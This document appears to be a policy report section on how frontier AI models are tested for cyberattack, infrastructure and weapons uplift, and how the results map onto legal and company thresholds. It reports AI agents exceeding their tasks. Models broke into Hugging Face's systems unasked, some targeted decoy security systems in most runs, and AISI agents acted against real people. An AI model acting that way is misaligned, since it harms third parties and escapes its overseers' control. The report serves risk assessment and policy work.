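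Testing a model against defenders is expensive, and the score depends on how good the defenders are. It also depends on whether they use AI, as real defenders will. A model that beats a team working by hand might lose to the same team using last year's model. A threshold meant to predict harm should therefore be based on tests against defenders who use AI, but nobody has published a convincing test of this kind.

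### What people gain from a model

Cyber ranges and benchmarks measure what a model does on its own. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people, which is closer to what most misuse thresholds describe. Early uplift trials in cyber found little improvement.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested people on a four-phase attack with and without a language model. Novices completed 39 phases with it and 32 without, while experts did slightly worse with it. Chance could easily explain both differences, and no novice finished all four phases in the hour allowed. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* repeated the exercise with better models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and three complete attack chains. It gave AI to half the participants. Most of the gains were again too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody in either group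 completed the harder chains.

That finding was out of date within a year. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands itself instead of only giving advice. Using publicly available models from early 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

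No novices took part in this follow-up, so it is not an uplift trial. One model also benefited from progress that another had left on the target system. But participants in the first trial mostly failed the harder challenges despite having eight hours, and someone who could install Claude Code would be unlikely to do much worse than the program does unaided. The improvement came partly from better models and partly from letting them act. A trial that gives its participants a chatbot may badly underestimate what an agent would add.

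Skilled people benefit from AI in a different way. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and gave an AI agent to one member of each pair, chosen at random. Each tester had eight hours on an identical copy of a network. Those with the agent reported more valid findings and got into more of the network, although the highest individual score went to someone working without it. Those with the agent also strayed more often onto machines they had no permission to test, which would not hinder a criminal.

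The agent used a modest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and when the researchers ran it alone, it did not gain a foothold on any internal machine. It might well have scored zero on a test like AISI's, yet it made skilled people more effective. The lowest level of the ladder could therefore miss it, and so could OpenAI's High threshold on a strict reading.

Other evidence suggests that experience matters more than the RAND follow-up implies. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a capture-the-flag competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with agents, and less skilled teams did worse with them. But the teams were not assigned at random, so the weaker teams that used agents may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

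### Outside the range

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws. No one had asked them to attack the company. The incident was an accident, not misuse, but it is relevant to misuse because the models attacked a working business rather than a network built for testing.

The incident shows that these abilities exist outside simulations. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such an attack would succeed, and models that get out of a test environment may come across easy targets first. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

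OpenAI then built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, adding decoys to see whether a model would target the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But the test measures a model's tendency to attack these systems without being told to, and a malicious user would give that instruction. Astra's result is therefore no evidence that it would be less useful to an attacker who got past its refusals.

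According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests that summer, and most of the models got in by basic means. In August AISI disclosed that its own agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Zero Energy ran with no internet connection. That is the right precaution, but it removes something an attacker would have, so the safest tests are likely to understate what the most capable models can do.

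Evidence from actual crime also changed during 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a study of 100 million posts from underground forums, which found that most cybercriminals were struggling to use AI. As late as September, Martin noted that attacks had not risen in line with the record number of software fixes. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the attackers were using familiar methods faster, more cheaply and more often. This would raise the number of attempts in an expected-harm estimate without requiring a model near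 the top of the ladder.

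## When an attack on infrastructure would count

An attack on infrastructure uses ordinary hacking skills but can cause physical harm, as a weapon can. The harm depends on who relies on the target and how long they can manage without it. A model with modest hacking skills could therefore contribute to far more harm than a much better model used against a different target. This makes infrastructure attacks hard to fit into rules that sort dangers by the tool an attacker uses.

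Developers and governments expect such attacks soon. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter saying that organizations had only months to prepare. The letter lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In *Cyber chief*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

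### Critical infrastructure in laws and company policies

California's vetoed bill gave infrastructure its own category. The version the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual assets, systems and networks whose loss would have "a debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. The definition doesn't list industries, so an obscure company that processes pharmacy payments could qualify. A small rural hospital might not, because California as a whole could manage without it.

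President Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses the term more loosely. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of critical infrastructure operators. A broad definition is acceptable there because the order uses the term to decide who should get help with defense. A law that blocks a model's release because of the harm it might do needs a clearer definition.

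SB 1047's infrastructure clause covered a model that carried out the attack itself and one that gave people "precise instructions" for it, so an attack could count even if people directed it. The clause also counted a "series of cyberattacks" together and referred to damage without limiting it to property. SB 53 and the laws modeled on it dropped these provisions, so an attack on a power station now has to meet the same general test as any other attack.

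Company thresholds mostly describe how well defended a target is. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "hardened real-world critical systems", and the company's published examples were a browser and an operating system rather than dams or power stations. Meta's thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum listed them in February 2026, include breaking into a fully patched corporate network that requires a second proof of identity at login. The Forum recommends starting threat modeling from outcomes such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, but the Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta thresholds it lists do not mention infrastructure. The Forum also acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what "best practice" security is.

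A threshold based on hardened targets can miss the most important attacks on infrastructure. The intruders who caused the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, the company's chief executive told the US Senate. Change Healthcare, a payments company whose 2024 outage disrupted hospitals across the United States, also had a remote-access portal without a second login check. A model well below Meta's threshold could have helped with either break-in.

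### Five past attacks

None of the best-known attacks on infrastructure depended on a frontier model, but they show where the legal thresholds lie. The comparison here assumes that a model materially helped with each attack. Even then, California's definition, on its plainest reading, would exclude them because people directed the attacks, so the comparison covers only the amount of harm and whether it came from a single incident.

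| Attack | Reported harm | Over $1 billion in property damage? | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries? | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion worldwide | Very probably | None known | Probably |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Perhaps $4 billion worldwide | Doubtful | No good evidence | Probably |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Pipeline shut for about five days; $4.4 million ransom | No | None known | Yes |
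| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion for its owner alone | Depends on what counts as property | Unknown | Yes |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Power cut to about 225,000 customers for hours in 2015, and to part of Kyiv for about an hour in 2016 | No | None known | Two incidents |

NotPetya is the clearest case. Russian military hackers released it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread by itself to companies around the world, wiping their computers. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Even if only an eighth of that was damage to machines and data, that part alone would exceed $1 billion. The attack came from one release of one program and did most of its damage within hours, so a court would probably treat it as a single incident.

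WannaCry, ransomware that also spread by itself, is harder to judge. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries, and the risk-modeling firm Cyence put the total cost at $4 billion. Property damage would reach $1 billion if 200,000 victims lost an average of $5,000 in equipment and data. Some lost far more, but many lost one aging computer. The UK's health department put the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million, most of it for repairing and upgrading computer systems.

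In the attacks on Ukraine's grid, intruders reached the controls and turned off the electricity in winter. These attacks come closest to what most people imagine as an "attack on infrastructure", but by the legal measures they caused some of the least harm in the table, because engineers restored power within hours. In the Colonial case, ransomware hit the company's business computers, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline was undamaged, but drivers on the East Coast ran short of fuel.

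### Lost business and property damage

Whether the attack on Change Healthcare would count could depend on what "property" means. UnitedHealth, its owner, reported $3.1 billion in costs for 2024, about $2.2 billion of it for responding to the attack and most of the rest for disrupted business. Rebuilding encrypted systems looks like repairing damaged property. Notifying roughly 190 million people that criminals had taken their data looks less like property damage, and losing revenue from customers who left even less so. If half the response costs were for repairs, the property damage would barely exceed $1 billion.

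UnitedHealth's figure also leaves out losses at hospitals and pharmacies that could not get paid. Those losses may have been very large, but most of their property was undamaged. This case would have fit SB 1047 more easily, since the bill required only $500 million in "damage".

An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exclusion of losses in share value among SB 53's amendments, but the exclusion does not settle whether other financial losses, such as lost revenue, count. Legislators who excluded one kind of financial loss by name may have meant to include the others, or they may have thought that lost revenue was not property and so needed no exclusion. A developer assessing a model's risk to ports or payment systems could therefore reach either conclusion.

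### Deaths from delayed care

When a cyberattack on a hospital kills someone, it usually does so indirectly, by delaying blood tests, diverting ambulances or locking doctors out of patients' records. After a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. The wait was one of several factors, which is typical of such deaths and makes them hard to count.

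Statistics can show that attacks caused deaths even when no individual death can be traced to one. Health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That range includes the legal threshold of 50 deaths, but the deaths came from many separate attacks, so they would not meet the single-incident test. Studies of the WannaCry attack found no rise in hospital deaths in England, although the health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

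Now suppose an attack disables every hospital in a region for a month. These hospitals normally have 600 deaths a month, and during the attack they have 660. Chance alone would typically move the monthly total by about 25, so an increase of 60 would be good evidence that the attack killed people. But nobody could tell which deaths the attack caused, and the true number might be 20 or 100.

This uncertainty matters less before an attack than after one. SB 53 defines a risk, so a developer can reasonably count expected deaths from delayed care without identifying any victim. A prosecutor or regulator who later had to show that an incident had killed more than 50 people would face a much harder task.

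### Many attacks with one cause

Suppose the imaginary model Heron finds a flaw in a controller that 2,000 water companies use. Over six months, several gangs exploit it and do $1 million of damage at each company, or $2 billion in total.

This could count as one incident because everything follows from one flaw and one act of assistance, or as several because different people chose to attack different victims at different times. SB 1047's reference to a "series" would have helped prosecutors, though it left open how closely related the attacks had to be. Reinsurers have long faced a similar problem with storms, and their contracts often count all losses within a fixed period, such as 72 hours, as one event. A rule like that would include NotPetya and exclude the water companies. The cutoff would be arbitrary, but developers would know what to plan for.

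The single-incident test makes some sense for a law about catastrophes, since ordinary crime also adds up to billions. It works poorly for infrastructure because utilities in different cities often buy the same equipment and so can share the same flaw. A rule that treated attacks exploiting the same flaw as one incident would address this danger better than one based only on time.

### Tests on simulated industrial controls

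The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called "Cooling Tower" for testing attacks on industrial controls. Completing it takes seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the controls, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could operate industrial equipment.

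AISI reported that by May 2026 a newer version had become the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It did better on the corporate network, which might mean that industrial systems are harder for models, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance.

In 2025, an AI agent briefly led a 48-hour industrial-control contest with more than 1,000 teams and solved 32 of the 34 challenges. Its operators paused it halfway through, and it finished sixth. The agent was clearly fast, but contest challenges are separate puzzles, so solving them is only limited evidence that an agent could take over a working plant.

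Like the corporate network, "Cooling Tower" has no defenders. At a real plant, operators might notice strange readings and take over by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015 when they went to substations to restore power. Many plants also have separate safety equipment that shuts down a dangerous process whatever the main controls are doing. To cause lasting damage, an attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the software.

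But parts of a real network could be easier to attack than a new simulation, because plants keep equipment for decades and may be unable to stop it for security updates. Either way, completing "Cooling Tower" shows that a model can get through a sequence of attack steps. It doesn't show how long a power outage would last, which largely determines whether an attack reaches the legal thresholds. A more useful range would include operators trying to restore service and measure how long they took.

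### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they could affect many products at once, however carefully engineers wrote the software. Cryptography protects bank logins and private messages and helps secure electrical grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). A serious weakness in it would be an extreme case of a single flaw making many attacks possible.

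The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not publish their methods. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that neither the companies nor the US government had identified the affected standards or said whether the discoveries weakened them or broke them completely.

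Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.

Anthropic had already shown publicly that its models could do this kind of work. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a significant attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The December findings are much more serious because they affected systems in use, which neither of the July findings did.

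The company cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and an earlier Anthropic policy, don't mention breaking cryptography, and neither do the Amazon and Meta thresholds in the Forum's list. OpenAI's Critical level might cover it indirectly if a model used a mathematical weakness to build working exploits or carry out a new kind of attack, but a proof that a cipher is weaker than experts believed would not be enough by itself. Google DeepMind's threshold could cover it if the expected harm was severe enough. Anthropic's recent usage rules name attacks on widely used encryption, but they restrict what customers may do and set no capability threshold.

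The US government learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them. The classified tests under Trump's June order may or may not include cryptography, and the order did not require developers to report discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

On December 2 the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting classified systems, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries. The three bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027 and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop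 new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Keeping the details secret gives defenders time to replace the affected systems, and publishing a working attack before they can do so would be reckless. But secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to judge how dangerous the models are. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the federal standards agency said very little and that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. The government could have named the affected algorithms without revealing how to attack them, although even that might have helped a skilled adversary know where to look.

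## Testing for help with weapons of mass casualty

Biology has no equivalent of the cyber range, so developers judge the danger from parts of the process. They want to know whether a model would let someone succeed who would otherwise fail. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called this the uplift of threat actors "who otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons.

A direct test of whether a model helps people make these weapons would have one group try to make one with the model and another group try without it. Such a test would be a crime, and the groups would have to be impossibly large. If one untrained person in 10,000 could succeed alone and two in 10,000 with a model, testers would need more than 200,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

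Developers therefore rely on substitutes. They give models written tests, have experts question them, ask people to write plans with and without a model, and occasionally run laboratory trials on harmless tasks.

### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which include images. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows practical knowledge that someone could misuse, but not an ability to make a weapon.

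Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16, and a ten-statement question about once in a thousand. Experts, who had up to half an hour per question and could look things up, averaged 22 percent. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

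That result made the test largely useless for ruling out risk, because developers could no longer argue that their models knew too little to be dangerous.

A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because a novice may be unable to get the same answers out of it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on eight sets of written and computer problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest, with either the internet alone or the internet plus several leading 2025 models. The models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. (The paper's headline 4.16-fold gain compares odds, not percentages.) On the virology test, novices with models scored 28 percent, ahead of the experts, while novices without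 them scored 5 percent.

The models usually scored higher on their own than novices did when using them, so the novices were missing or rejecting good answers. The models gave no uplift on one set of problems, where the group with them scored 53 percent and the group without them scored 58 percent. Everyone in that exercise received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had already supplied most of the help a model could give. However, a mistake in the instructions and some refusals complicate the comparison.

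### Expert questioning and planning trials

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model and judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. They can follow up on a vague answer or spot a subtle error that a fixed test would miss. But without a comparison group, they cannot measure uplift. They also know which questions to ask, which a novice often does not.

Planning trials add a comparison group. Participants plan all or part of an attack, some with a model and some with only the internet, and experts grade the plans. The first large trials, in early 2024, found little benefit from using a model. RAND's Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest gave 36 people of mixed expertise several weeks to work in small teams. All the plans had major flaws. Teams with one model did slightly worse than those with only the internet, and teams with another did slightly better,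 but chance could explain both differences.

OpenAI's study compared 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023 and provide almost no evidence about current ones.

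Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 found a much larger effect. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of five times would add significant risk. The result was below the lower figure, but with so few participants the margin was too small to be reassuring. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), this trial was among the tests that led the company to adopt precautionary safeguards for the model.

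One serious mistake can ruin a plan, so scoring 2.5 times as high does not make it 2.5 times as likely to work. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan contained errors that would have made it fail.

### At the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work rather than plans. Active Site, the researchers' organization, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, both groups worked without guidance on harmless tasks that stood in for those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the results did not know which group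 each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and METR reports that several lowered their estimates of the current risk.

The detailed results show somewhat more sign that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but their 95 percent range, 0.74 to 2.62,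 is also consistent with AI having no effect.

The trial was too small to answer its main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The results still make a very large effect on individual tasks unlikely, at least for novices using the models of that time.

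Modest gains at each stage could still compound. If AI made each of three stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 2.7 times as likely. The combined result shows no sign of such an increase, but with only nine successes across both groups, one could easily have gone undetected.

### Why models beat experts on paper but barely help at the bench

The written trial found large uplift and the laboratory trial found little, although both tested novices using models from about the same time. The models' age therefore cannot explain the difference, though newer models may change the results of future trials.

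Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, using the right terms and including the facts that matter. A beginner whose cells are dying may not notice, or may not know what to tell the model. Many participants in the laboratory trial also made limited use of the models. Forty percent never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped with the diagnosis. Both groups called YouTube the most helpful resource. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

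Another common explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how gained by doing a task and hard to write down. If this is the main barrier, a chatbot can't remove it, however much biology it can explain. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, disputes this. Its paper *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term covers very different skills. It estimates that people learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and can carry out a routine procedure within weeks or months, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. It adds that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills.

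The laboratory trial partly supports them. Growing cells is a standard example of tacit skill, yet more than half the novices without AI managed it. Far fewer people in either group managed to assemble DNA, a task that begins with choosing the right materials, which someone can do entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations to see what had gone wrong. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the obstacle. But many had also requested materials they did not need, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high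 as 41 percent.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose well may also work more carefully. Still, the reanalysis shows that wrong advice held many novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

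Even so, newer models still make mistakes in planning experiments. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test on planning routine DNA work, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a workable plan 27 percent of the time. Given ten tries at each of 50 tasks, it solved 36 at least once. Most failures were errors that an experienced biologist would catch when checking the plan, and few came from missing basic knowledge. An expert could therefore pick out a workable plan, but a novice might not be able to.

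Tacit skill thus seems to explain less of the disappointing laboratory result than it first did. Wrong advice and the small number of successes explain much of it, and wrong advice is the easier problem for better models to fix. A trial like Active Site's with 2026 models would test this. The original cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but METR argues that developers and governments should aim for two such trials a year, each covering several models.

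Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that models can write working instructions for a laboratory robot, although in its physical test a person still had to photograph the equipment and tell the model where everything was. Professional laboratories have gone further. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to make a harmless laboratory method 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a similar project in Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory. Both projects had equipment and expertise that Active Site's novices lacked, so their results are better evidence of what AI adds for professionals than for novices.

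### Trials with experts

Experts start closer to being able to build a weapon than novices do, so less help from a model could be enough. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five worrying uses of Claude in biology. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists. This suggests that undergraduates may be the wrong people to study in trials, though it does not show that any of the scientists was building a weapon.

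Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview through expert questioning and planning trials. Biologists with doctorates earned 64 percent of the available marks with the model and 37 percent with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
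| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed expertise | Attack plans | Major flaws | No significant change |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written answers | — | Up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 people per group | Plans for obtaining a weapon | 25% of marks | 63% of marks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer problems | About 5% correct | About 17% correct |
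| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctorates | Biological plans | 37% of marks | 64% of marks |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also concerns help for experts, and the company has found it harder to decide whether its models cross it. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later judged that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold too, again with some uncertainty. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explained that the model shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

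In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by giving experts 16 hours to work with it on two stand-in problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

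These figures suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time without yet supplying the judgment they need. But the figures are opinions and estimates, and graders may misjudge how long someone else's work would have taken. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold but asks what score would have put it above. MCNAIR, reviewing the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, called for new tests of expert-level help, larger human trials and independent risk assessments. Outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic's models are to the threshold unless Anthropic commits to a score in advance.

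### Chemical weapons

Anthropic's thresholds group chemical weapons with biological ones, but chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so their worst case is much smaller than a pandemic. A chemical attack can still cause enough harm to meet the legal thresholds. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

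Public tests for chemistry are less developed than those for biology. The 2024 WMDP benchmark has 408 multiple-choice questions on chemistry and 1,273 on biology, and none of the main uplift trials gave participants a chemistry task in a laboratory. International controls on dangerous chemicals make this gap less worrying, because a person with excellent instructions still needs the materials. But the controls work only if someone enforces them, and they don't measure how much a model helps.

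Specialized models are also a concern. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recalls an experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery program in reverse and got designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The researchers made none of them, and a computer design is a long way from a working weapon. But the program was far too small to be covered by laws with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and a test of chatbots would not have found it.

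### Radiological and nuclear weapons

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, which governments guard closely and a chatbot's advice cannot replace. A model could matter more to a government that already has the material and wants to solve an engineering problem faster, but a trial with novices would not measure that.

Much of the knowledge needed for a realistic nuclear test is classified, so companies cannot write the questions themselves. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, whose specialists can test models in secret. In August 2025 they announced a classifier that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. That figure measures a safeguard, and the public still does not know how much the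 models themselves could help. Publishing the questions might reveal classified information, but the government could say whether a model had passed and what it would do if one failed.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and would probably do more damage through contamination than through immediate deaths. A 1987 radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, killed four people, but authorities had to screen more than 100,000 and demolish several houses. A deliberate release in a business district might therefore exceed California's $1 billion threshold without coming near 50 deaths or serious injuries, if a court counted cleanup costs as property damage.

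### How much information adds

Critics argue that these thresholds overstate the danger because attackers usually lack more than information. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons still failed. The laboratory trial found no significant gain in finishing the core tasks, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far the available tests are from estimating real-world risk. According to MIT Technology Review, quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough.

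Forecasters also expect risk to rise more slowly than uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This makes sense if novices with AI are only one of several possible causes. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports a related argument that cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but a state program would mostly find ways around these limits, so other governments have to deter it.

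A small increase in the chance of an enormous harm can still matter. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a model raises it by a tenth. That adds an expected 100 deaths a year, but no trial of a few hundred people could detect the increase. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-aided weapons or cyberattacks within five years above 10 percent, even with practical safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The estimate combines several kinds of weapon with cyberattacks, so it cannot show how worried the experts were about biological weapons.

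This reasoning can justify too much, because someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to warrant any restriction. The numbers in the pandemic example are invented, and nobody has good ones, which is why Anterola and colleagues could not set a numerical threshold for biology. Safeguards also do harm if they slow research on vaccines or treatments. The argument for precaution is strongest for measures that a developer can later relax, such as blocking dangerous questions while exempting verified biologists. It is weaker for withholding a useful model from everyone. Releasing a model's weights is a harder case, because the developer cannot take them back if novices succeed in a later trial.

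## Why a test result may not settle the question

Testers examine one version of a model, with particular tools and for a limited time. Developers then use the result to predict what many people could do with the model over months or years. Most of the resulting errors make the model look weaker than it is, because an attacker can keep trying after the testers stop.

### Too little effort, too little computing

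A model's score can understate its abilities if testers elicit them badly. Most people advised by a chatbot failed the harder of RAND's hacking challenges, while a program that let newer models run commands solved them all. A similar problem may have lowered scores in Anthropic's November biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says the teams had "significant operational issues", which it links to the software around the model and not necessarily to the model's ability.

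The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends asking each question in several ways, because a score can depend on the wording. Probably the best check is to give a second team the same budget and pay it to beat the first team's score. If the second team succeeds easily, the first score was too low.

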